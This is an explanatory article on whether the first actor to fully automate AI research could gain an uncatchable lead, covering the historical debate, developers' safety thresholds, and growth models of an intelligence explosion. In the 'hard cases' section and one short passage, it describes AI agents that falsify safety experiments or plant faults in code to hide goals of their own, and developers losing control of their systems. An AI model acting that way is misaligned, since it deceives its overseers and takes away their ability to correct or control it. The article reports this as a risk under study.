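# Sole possession of fully automated AI research as a threshold for runaway dominance

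## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

Sole possession of fully automated AI research is a proposed threshold in the development of artificial intelligence (AI). The claim is that the first company or state to hand all of its AI research to AI systems, while nobody else could, would gain a lead that no rival could close. Each improvement would make its systems better researchers, so the next improvement would come sooner, and its lead over anyone who started later would grow at an increasing rate. People who accept the claim usually add that such a lead would in time become economic and military dominance.

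Suppose, using invented numbers, that three companies build AI systems and one of them is four months ahead. In January the leader finds that its newest system can do everything its research staff does, and it sets many thousands of copies to work. The other two will reach the same point in May. In an ordinary year, a four-month lead amounts to four months of progress, which customers may barely notice. But if the automated staff makes progress ten times as fast as the old one did, by May the leader has made forty months' worth of progress at the old pace. Its rivals then automate too. They are still only four months behind on the calendar, but their systems are forty months behind the leader's, measured at the old pace. That capability gap stays at forty months if everyone now progresses at the same constant speed, and it widens if speed keeps rising with the quality of the systems.

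### The feedback loop

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work that produces better AI systems. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides this work between the two main jobs at leading AI companies. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve resources. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs, collect data and build the simulated environments in which models train. Full automation means that AI systems do all of this at least as well as the human staff, so that removing the staff would not slow the work.

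The work also uses computing power, or compute. Developers need it to train models and run experiments, and an automated laboratory would also need it to run the AI systems that act as researchers. More compute requires more chips and data centres. Software progress means improving AI on existing hardware, through better algorithms, data and methods.

That distinction matters because the loop can run quickly through software. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer can put an improved system back to work on research almost at once, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They describe a loop in which better and faster AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then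 produces better AI systems. They estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at roughly today's running costs, a single leading developer's present compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

Older technologies have loops of this sort too. For instance, better computer chips run better chip-design software. If automated AI research differs, it is because the current generation would do a larger share of the work of making the next one.

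### Why this is more than market leadership

A company with a large market share earns high profits, which attract rivals who copy the product, hire the people who made it, or sell something nearly as good for less. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observes in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that even when anyone is free to copy an idea, its originator can have an effective monopoly until others do, because copying takes time and effort.

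The claim is that once one company alone has fully automated AI research, rivals copy its systems too late to catch up. The leader's most important product is the automated workforce that builds its next system. By the time a rival has reproduced one system, the leader has stopped using it and has been doing research faster in the meantime. Rivals may keep spending and trying, but they no longer narrow the gap. Evidence that catching up gets harder the longer the leader has been ahead would therefore support the claim, while evidence that an AI company is very profitable or has most of the customers does little to support it.

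### From Good to the dominance doctrine

The idea that AI could improve AI is old. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. He reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Good was comparing machines with people, and writers began to discuss rivalry between the owners of different machines later.

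The idea was central to a debate that the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky held on their blog in late 2008, later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky used the word "foom" for what he expected, which a summary of his that *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reproduces describes as "a fast, local increase in capability". By "fast" he meant weeks or hours. Hanson could not accept the "local" part. He asked readers to imagine a firm called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are each useful for improving the others. UberTool keeps its main improvements to itself and repeats the process until its costs are low enough that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working.

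Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team tried in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better ones. In 1968 it showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding, and it dispersed without displacing much. Hanson concluded that good tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's project lacked recursion. He argued that writing and science are powerful but leave the human brain much as it was, whereas an AI able to rewrite itself would improve the thing that does the inventing.

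Hanson listed factors that decide how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest, including how much past wins help a firm win again and how much information leaks to others. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input. They disagreed about how large each factor would be for AI, and neither had data on that.

Bostrom gave the argument its standard vocabulary in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. He also described a "crossover", the point beyond which a system's own actions drive most of its further improvement, an earlier idea closely related to the threshold discussed here. He thought the transition was more likely to take minutes to years than decades, and that a single project would probably go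 through it alone. Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that he could not see how one small project could out-innovate the rest of the world. He argued that if better software makes it easier to write more software, that should help people outside the project nearly as much as those inside it.

Part of this reply is out of date. Hanson had in mind a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, but Chan and colleagues report that leading AI companies are now deploying more capital, as a share of US output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. His point that the feedback loop works for everybody does not depend on the project being small, though, and it still needs an answer.

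The AI researcher Paul Christiano later replaced Hanson as the main advocate of gradual takeoff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano had already outlined his position in a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. He agreed that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. Without such changes, he saw little reason to think AI exceptional. On this view, whether one project gains a decisive advantage depends almost entirely on how fast capability improves. Kokotajlo (2019) disagreed in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, arguing that even gradual progress could leave one project decisively ahead.

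More recent versions of the claim are about states rather than projects. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) would give "a decisive economic and military advantage". He thought a lead of a few months could be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion, because those months might separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in a 2025 essay on export controls that a temporary lead could become a durable advantage. Anthropic had predicted in an earlier pitch deck that companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. Unlike most versions of the claim, this one has a date and can now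 be checked.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) groups these statements under the name "dominance doctrine". It reports that adherents expect AI systems eventually to do most or all of the work of AI research. Human ability would then no longer limit the pace of research, and the systems might even ease shortages of chips or energy by speeding up hardware design and production. Whoever reached this point first, even by a small margin, could make their lead insurmountable. The leader could then develop weapons and defences good enough to neutralise its opponents with few resources, and could use force or the threat of it to shut down every other AI programme. Some adherents hope instead that a coalition of democracies would use its lead to bargain for a non-proliferation agreement. They do not generally predict with confidence that the democracies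 will be first.

### The argument in six premises

*Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that the case for racing looks straightforward but rests on several hidden premises, each of which needs its own analysis. The same is true of the claim about automated research. The full claim is as follows.

1. AI systems can take over all of AI R&D.
2. Once they have done so, progress accelerates, when it might have held steady or faded.
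3. Limits on compute do not stop the acceleration.
4. The leader's capability gap widens faster than followers can close it.
5. The leader's techniques do not reach its rivals in time, whether through publication, theft, departing staff or independent discovery.
6. The lead converts into power over others.

The conclusion requires all six premises to be true. If each had an independent four-in-five chance of being true, the chance of all six would be about one in four. But the premises are not independent, because very fast acceleration would leave less time for techniques to spread. Someone who is confident of premise 2 therefore has some reason to be more confident of premises 4 and 5.

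People disagree about Premise 1 mainly over whether AI can take over the last parts of AI R&D, and less over whether automation is heading that way. Chan and colleagues think AI systems are on track to automate most AI R&D within a few years, and possibly all of it. Some experts at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe expected a plateau, with AI still short of human performance in at least some key areas. The workshop reached no consensus on acceleration. Toner and colleagues doubt that new evidence will settle the matter in advance, because each side can explain the other's best examples in its own terms. An obstacle that one person considers permanent may look to another like a temporary problem with the software tools.

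Even people who take the explosion seriously have doubts about compute. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, who holds that automating the research effort would be useful but would not by itself produce enormous gains in capability. Tom Davidson of the research non-profit Forethought, who has done much of the work on how an explosion might unfold, called limited compute the strongest objection to it. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan raises a separate worry about data, arguing that AI systems will need real-world information that reasoning cannot supply. Davidson is less sure that this limit applies to AI research itself, since the laboratories produce the relevant data through their own work.

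Hanson disagrees with Yudkowsky and Aschenbrenner about premises 4 and 5. Bostrom's book is a main source of the argument, but his 2017 paper also gives a reason for caution. He reasons that if every developer had the same algorithms, they would differ mainly in compute and data, and one developer would be less likely to monopolise the benefits. How far the claim holds may therefore depend on how secretive the leader is, which is partly the leader's choice.

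Some workshop participants found it self-evident that AI good enough to automate AI research would be good at much else. Others expected it to need costly data and slow trial and error before it could do much in manufacturing or biomedicine, and such a delay would give rivals and governments time to respond. Amadori and colleagues describe a "replacement doctrine" whose adherents expect AI to take over much human work without letting any one actor dominate the rest.

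The six premises also leave out the assumption that the leader can control what it has built. Amadori and colleagues use this assumption to distinguish the dominance doctrine from what they call the extinction doctrine. Adherents of both expect much the same pace of progress, but those who hold the extinction doctrine expect the developer that wins the race to lose control of its systems along with everyone else. Amadori and colleagues add that even if the leader keeps control, it is unclear whether a victorious state could remain internally stable.

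## What counts as full automation, and what counts as sole possession?

People use "full automation" and "sole possession" loosely, and someone could accept the argument on one reading of these terms and reject it on another. A company whose AI systems write all of its code, for example, may still not have automated enough to keep its rivals from catching up.

### Ability, share of work and speed

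Some definitions of automated AI research are based on what AI systems can do, others on how much of the work they actually do, and others on how fast AI progress has become. The share of work is hard to define. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that automation comes in degrees, from an AI that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that carry out every step. The steps can also change, since people may move from running experiments to checking that AI systems ran them properly.

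Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) defines ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation) as AI that can fully automate AI research. Forethought concedes that this is vague, because a company could replace each researcher with one slightly better AI system, which would add little research labour, or with a million far better ones. It therefore specifies that ASARA can "replace every human researcher at an AI company", with 30 AI systems per researcher, each as able as that person and 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labour by 900.

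These systems are no more talented than the people they replace. Forethought ranks ASARA below the "superhuman AI researcher" of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress. It considers ASARA probably closer to that scenario's "superhuman coder", which matches the best programmers but has worse judgement about which research is worth doing. This comparison must be about overall usefulness, because AI with poor judgement could not replace the researchers who now decide which research to do.

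### The developers' thresholds

Three leading developers have put thresholds of this kind into their safety policies, mainly to decide when they need stronger security and oversight.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has two alternative tests for whether Anthropic's models cross the threshold. The substitution test is met if the models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at competitive costs, meaning within a factor of five. The acceleration test is met if Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities, compared both with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or compute,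 accounts for much of the doubling.

Doubling here means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold improvement. At double the rate, the improvement would be about 81-fold. Anthropic (2026) clarified this in April, after readers noticed that the earlier wording could also mean doubling researchers' productivity. That would be easier to achieve, since twice the research input does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

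Anthropic can cross its threshold on a forecast because the acceleration test includes expected progress, and it said in a November 2026 securities filing that it had crossed it. The test also leaves a lot to judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the independent evaluator METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed what METR calls the company's early warning threshold. Although METR had extensive access to internal data, it reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations.

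OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a "High" and a "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to a 2024 baseline. It reaches Critical if it can recursively improve itself, which OpenAI equates with "fully automated AI R&D". Either of two indicators is enough to meet the Critical level. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a generational improvement in models, such as from o1 to o3, "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", with that pace sustained for several months.

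OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would develop the framework further, but was still applying the framework's cybersecurity threshold when it released GPT-6 Astra in September.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the lagging indicator comes too late, because about three years of progress could accumulate before anyone acts on it, and that nobody has defined a "generational improvement". The first objection is weaker if OpenAI promptly recognises a superhuman research scientist, since the leading indicator would then apply first. But "superhuman research scientist" is not much easier to measure. Treating either indicator as sufficient is also a problem, because OpenAI would have to call a laboratory's research fully automated if it became five times as fast, even if people still made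 the important decisions.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, sets separate levels for accelerating AI research and automating it. A model reaches the acceleration level if Google has used it to develop AI and this has resulted in "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the automation level if it "can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" trying to improve AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost. "Any team" could mean any single team or all the teams at once. An AI that could replace any one team while the others kept working and told it what they needed might be unable to replace them all.

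### Two thresholds from a workshop

Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, proposed two thresholds after a workshop with 20 participants from several countries. They intended the thresholds as non-binding aids to communication.

Threshold One is the point at which AI agents "automate most internal research and engineering". The test is whether a laboratory would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by "laying off half of the lab's software engineers and researchers". This is the only definition here that measures how much a laboratory depends on AI in practice. The test may be easier to pass than "automate most" suggests, because researchers working in parallel get in each other's way, so losing half of them would cost less than half the output. If output grew with the square root of the number of staff, for example,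 dismissing half of them would cut output by 29%. AI agents that raised output by a little over 40% would then pass the test, though few people would call that automating most of the work.

Threshold Two requires AI agents that can "rapidly improve" to "catastrophic capabilities" with "little compute" and "little human assistance". Clymer and colleagues take these conditions to mean roughly within a year, with less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training, and with help from no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills. They think laboratories might automate research without crossing this threshold, if rapid software progress with little compute turns out to be impossible.

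| Threshold | Condition | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought: ASARA | 30 AI systems at 30 times human speed can replace each researcher | Ability, in a fixed quantity |
| Anthropic: substitution | Models could replace all research staff at competitive cost | Ability |
| Anthropic: acceleration | The company observes or expects doubled progress, plausibly because of automation | Speed |
| OpenAI: Critical, leading indicator | A superhuman research-scientist agent exists | Ability |
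| OpenAI: Critical, lagging indicator | A new model generation takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Speed |
| Google: automation | AI can do the work of any capabilities team at similar cost | Ability |
| Google: acceleration | Use of AI has raised progress well above historical rates | Speed |
| Clymer and colleagues: One | Losing AI agents would cost more than losing half the technical staff | Share of work |
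| Clymer and colleagues: Two | AI agents can reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, with little compute or help | Ability and speed |

### Cases that pass one test and fail another

Suppose a company employs 1,000 researchers at $1 million each per year, and builds AI that does any of their jobs equally well for $3 million a year. The AI passes Anthropic's substitution test but probably fails Google's automation test, because three times the cost is hardly comparable. The company has no reason to expect faster progress, because its existing budget would buy only enough AI to do a third of the researchers' work. It would sensibly keep the people.

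At another company, AI systems write all the code and run every experiment, fifty scientists decide what to try, and the pace of progress doubles. The company passes Anthropic's acceleration test and Google's, and very probably Threshold One. But if the fifty scientists left, the systems would pursue poor ideas, so the company has not fully automated its research. Something like this may already be happening. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR found development to be moving "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, and Anthropic still employs research staff.

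People may also stay involved by choice. OpenAI says in *Building standards for the next phase of AI* that it wants to build an automated AI researcher while "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop". If those people only check the work, removing them would not slow it and might speed it up. The company could then automate the research fully but would not be doing so. Forethought's model excludes this situation by assuming that the developer never pauses to understand a result, make a system safe or assess a legal risk.

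### Four dimensions of sole possession

Sole possession means that one actor has fully automated AI R&D and no rival has it or can get access to it. Whether a real actor meets that description depends on four things.

The actor in sole possession could be a team, a company, a state or an alliance. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that if a laboratory needs far fewer researchers, decisions about dangerous capabilities could fall to a handful of people with few checks on them. Sole possession might then belong to a small group inside the company. Because of this possibility, Anthropic recommends that, at its automated-R&D threshold, developers restrict what insiders can do with the models, "up to and including the company's CEO".

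**How long it is alone.** The length of time on the calendar means little without the speed of progress during it.

Sole possession depends partly on whether others can rent or copy the system. A rival that can do either doesn't need its own automated researcher. Clymer and colleagues note that someone who stole the critical software could build more powerful systems without first assembling a talented research workforce.

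One question about sole possession is whether the holder controls the system, because a company can own the computers and the model and still be unable to make the model pursue the company's aims.

### Hard cases

*Two companies automate three weeks apart.* Forethought estimates that ASARA would initially make software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. If that pace held steady, a three-week lead would be worth a median of 24 weeks of software progress at the old rate, with a range of 6 to 96 weeks. The lead could therefore be trivial or worth nearly two years. The leader could also waste it. In August 2026 OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it intended to deploy. A full stop of that length would use up most of a three-week lead. OpenAI's lagging indicator would not help anyone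 identify the leader in time, because it requires several months of sustained speed and both companies would have automated long before then.

*A company sells access to the model it uses.* OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described GPT-6 Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. If a company sold a fully automated researcher this way, at a price rivals could afford and in quantities they could use, it would not have sole possession, because their research would speed up too. But the seller could raise the price, ration the supply, refuse to serve competitors or withhold some of the model's abilities. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said that access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities would be more limited, and a company could restrict AI research capabilities in the same way. The seller could therefore regain sole possession almost at once, unless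 its rivals had used the system to build their own.

*A rival copies the model but lacks the compute to run it at scale.* Suppose the leader runs 900 researchers' worth of AI labour for every researcher it used to employ, as Forethought's definition implies. A thief with 1% of the leader's compute could run only 9 for each of those researchers, which is still a large research staff, and would have far less compute for experiments. A copied model might also be worth less than it seems at Google's acceleration level, where Google expects the speed-up to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". Google considers theft much more dangerous at its automation level, provided that the thief has "adequate computational resources". Theft by a state with large data centres could therefore end sole possession, but theft by a criminal gang probably would not.

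If two American companies automate their research and nobody abroad does, neither company has sole possession, because each has a rival. The United States has sole possession relative to other states, but only if it can direct at least one of the companies and keep the technology from foreign rivals. Legal authority would not be enough, because officials would also have to know what the companies had built and find people able to run it. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues noted that the American and British government institutes that test AI assessed models only before external release and had no mechanism for tracking systems in internal use. In an alliance, the member whose company owns the system might not share it with the others, in which case that member, rather than the alliance, would have sole possession.

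*A system does all the research but does not follow its owner's aims.* Clymer and colleagues describe how AI agents with goals of their own might falsify safety experiments or plant faults in code to hide those goals. The owner might notice nothing, since the systems would keep getting better and the lead over other companies would grow as fast as if the owner were in control. But the owner would be unable to use that lead, and if anyone came to dominate, it might be the AI system.

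### The version that the argument needs

Defining full automation partly by speed, as OpenAI's lagging indicator does, would make the argument circular. Premise 2 is the claim that progress accelerates once AI has taken over the research, which is true by definition if "taken over" already means that progress has accelerated. The argument instead needs a test of ability, which AI systems pass if they can do all of the work that the human staff does. It also needs a condition on cost and quantity, because the company with the $3 million AI researchers passes a pure ability test and gains nothing. ASARA comes closest to meeting these requirements, although its factor of 900 is only one possible choice. The developer must also put the systems to work, without keeping people in roles that hold up the research.

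If sole possession had to last long enough for the leader to become uncatchable, premise 4 would also be true by definition. A better definition is that an actor has sole possession on any day when no rival of the same kind (company against company, or state against state) can run a comparable automated workforce, whether built, copied or rented. This leaves open how many such days would matter. Under this definition, a seller does not have sole possession while its rivals can rent enough from it to keep up, even if it could cut them off. A rival that steals the system but lacks the data centres to run a comparable workforce does not end the leader's sole possession.

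Control is necessary only for premise 6. A leader could pull away from every other developer with a system it did not control, but that lead would not give the leader power over anyone.

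## Would full automation make AI progress accelerate?

Replacing a company's researchers with a far larger number of AI systems would almost certainly speed up its research. Premise 2 also requires progress to keep getting faster afterwards. Progress could jump to five times the old pace and stay there, or it could keep accelerating on the same hardware, which would be a software-driven intelligence explosion. Which of these happens depends mainly on whether the AI workforce grows faster than further improvements become harder to find.

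### The size of the automated workforce

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Chan and colleagues get their figure of millions of researchers by dividing the number of tokens a developer can generate in a day by the number needed for one researcher's working day. They estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. If the number of tokens per researcher-day could be ten times higher or lower, the range is 2 million to 200 million.

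This assumes that AI as good as a human expert will need about as much computing power to run as today's models. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider a less favourable case in which the first such systems have to "think" for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million of them would then do the work of a few thousand people. The estimate also assumes that all of OpenAI's capacity for running models would go to research, though much of it now serves customers. If only a tenth did, the central figure would be 2 million.

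Either way, the automated workforce would soon grow. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, partly because of cheaper hardware but substantially because of better software. They expect that even if efficiency kept improving at its current pace, an automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

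A workforce thousands of times larger would speed up progress by a much smaller factor. Forethought's median estimate is that 900 times as much research labour would initially make progress eight times faster. This estimate draws on several rough methods. In a survey, five AI researchers gave answers that imply about a tenfold speed-up in software progress when asked for a total, and 28-fold when asked about separate sources of gain. A simple economic calculation gives 15-fold. Forethought chose a lower number partly because weaker AI systems will already have found many of the easy improvements before research is fully automated.

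### The growth model

Eth and Davidson explain the feedback with a toy example. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same hardware can run two systems. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the next takes six papers, which two systems write in three months. The doubling after that takes 18 papers, which four systems write in four and a half months. Progress slows because each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the number of systems keeps growing.

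Now suppose that each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The second doubling requires three papers, which two systems write in a month and a half, and the third takes a little over a month. Improvements are still getting harder to find, but the number of systems is growing faster than the number of papers needed. Progress accelerates as long as that factor is below two, because each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of systems.

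Economists who study innovation use a more general equation, which Chan and colleagues apply to AI:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. E is effective research labour, the amount of useful research work going on at one time. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is less than 1, the gain is smaller because they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder it becomes to find improvements as the software gets better.

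While people do the research, E grows only if the company hires more of them. Under full automation, better software supplies more labour, so E = kA, where k is a constant. Substituting kA for E gives:

dA/dt = k^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, or proportional improvement per unit of time:

growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

The returns to research effort, r, is the ratio λ/β. As software improves, its growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r is exactly 1, and falls if r is below 1. In the toy example, r is about 0.6 in the slowing case and 1.7 in the accelerating one.

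Good was certain that an intelligence explosion would follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that diminishing returns or a bottleneck could prevent it. They also roughly estimate that, with today's partly automated research, acceleration would sustain itself only if a one-point rise on a composite index of AI capabilities made AI R&D at least 15% more productive. They put the recent effect at about 9% and rising.

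The assumption that E is proportional to A is easy to defend if "better software" means AI that is cheaper to run, since halving the running cost doubles the number of researchers. It is harder to defend if "better" means more capable. Chan and colleagues assume that gains in capability add labour in the same proportion, but concede that this is questionable. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), capability gains that do not make AI cheaper to run leave the number of automated researchers fixed, and a fixed number cannot sustain even steady exponential growth. The assumption could also be too cautious. Chan and colleagues note that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might never replace one genius, in which case a gain in capability would be worth more than a proportional gain in numbers.

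### A worked example

Chan and colleagues average the central estimates for three fields of AI, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and so an r of about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, which is roughly how long software improvements alone now take to halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. The total time for n doublings, in months, is:

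4.5 × (1 − 0.76^n) / (1 − 0.76)

| Doubling | Software quality (start = 1) | Length of this doubling (months) | Time since full automation (months) | Pace of progress (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.4 | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.6 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 1.5 | 14.0 | 3.9 |
| 6 | 64 | 1.1 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| 7 | 128 | 0.9 | 16.0 | 6.6 |
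| 8 | 256 | 0.7 | 16.7 | 8.7 |
| 9 | 512 | 0.5 | 17.2 | 11.4 |

After about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at the initial pace takes about five weeks. Five of the nine doublings come in the last five months. If the pattern continued, software would double infinitely many times before month 19, which is impossible, so the equation can describe progress well only for a limited period.

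The curve starts at today's pace and leaves out any initial speedup from the new workforce. If full automation immediately made software progress eight times as fast, as in Forethought's median estimate, all the times in the table would be divided by eight, and nine doublings would take about two months.

The curve would be much flatter with a lower λ, even if r stayed the same, because the growth rate depends on λ − β, which equals λ × (1 − 1/r). Economists usually take λ to be at most 1, and Forethought uses 0.6. With λ at 0.6 and r still at 1.39, each doubling would take 89% as long as the last. Nine doublings would take about 27 months. Progress would take about three years to become ten times as fast, and by then software would be roughly a million times better. The 17-month figure is therefore only one of many that are possible with the same r.

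### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over their work, because the equation also describes human research. If software has improved at a steady rate, the growth in research effort must have just offset the growing difficulty. r then equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if software doubles 1.4 times while the number of researchers doubles once, r is 1.4.

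The numbers in the worked example come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in 2025. They measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field, and compared it with gains in efficiency. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. But the 90% credible intervals reported by Chan and colleagues are wide: 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models lies wholly above 1. If r were 0.8 and λ were still 1.40, the nine doublings in the table would take nearly eleven years.

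Counting authors is also a crude way to measure research effort. Language models use ideas from computer vision, for example, so a count of language researchers omits some of the people responsible for the progress. A count that included every neighbouring field would include many people who contributed nothing. If the number of omitted researchers grew more slowly than the number counted, the estimate of r would be too low, and if it grew faster, the estimate would be too high.

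Eth and Davidson collect estimates of r from a wider set of fields. The central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. For algorithms in general, they compare a median efficiency gain of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates, which gives an r of about 4. They put little weight on this figure. Their overall guess is between 1 and 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware stops growing.

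Forethought's later paper shows how much judgement goes into such a guess. It starts from the 1.4 for image recognition and doubles it to 2.8, on the grounds that training efficiency also makes models more capable. Improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, raise it to 4. The paper then cuts the figure to 3 because compute for experiments would no longer grow, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for easy gains at each new scale of hardware. A last reduction, for returns that get worse over time, leaves 1.2. Several of these corrections are much larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1, so a modest change to any of them could turn an explosion into a slowdown. Forethought's range, 0.4 to 3.6, reflects this. Forethought puts the probability that progress would accelerate after the initial jump at about 60%.

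### Whether past progress depended on growing compute

All these estimates come from years when developers were rapidly buying more compute. If some of the software progress happened only because compute was growing, the true r for a fixed stock of hardware is lower.

One study found that the compute needed to train a language model to a given performance fell by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues later removed or replaced the main innovations of that period in small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated from other studies that further innovations added less than another tenfold.

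Much of the missing progress seems to come from innovations whose benefits grow with scale. The largest is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the LSTM. The transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as an LSTM to reach a low level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth as much to reach a higher level. Extending this trend to the training budgets of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data gives a further 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the total gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

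A developer that had kept its compute constant would therefore have gained far less from the same discoveries. This is a serious problem for the high estimates of r, but cutting them by 88% would be a mistake, because someone had to invent the transformer before more compute could multiply its benefits. Gundlach and colleagues also trained only small models, with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so their conclusions about large models depend on extending the trends a long way. They ran no experiments on training data and did not study the methods developed since 2023 for training models to reason.

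An essay for the research institute Epoch AI suggests that estimates of r for language models may be too low, because they assumed that software progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability about threefold a year. Its writer thinks the current reduction is about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Since r is proportional to the growth rate of software, this correction alone would roughly double it. The writer nevertheless now thinks an explosion is less likely than before, because of the dependence on compute, and gives a probability of about 15% to software improving by a factor of 100,000 in a year.

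The same essay also suggests that better data could offer a way around the problem. AI capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which better data may explain. If automated researchers could keep improving data and training environments, they might depend less on scale than past researchers did.

### Working in parallel

The growth model assumes that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many are already at work. With λ at 1.40, Forethought's 900-fold increase in research labour would immediately make progress about 13,700 times as fast, and software would double every 15 minutes. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such models may fail for very large amounts of labour, because economists have tested them only on growth of a few percent a year.

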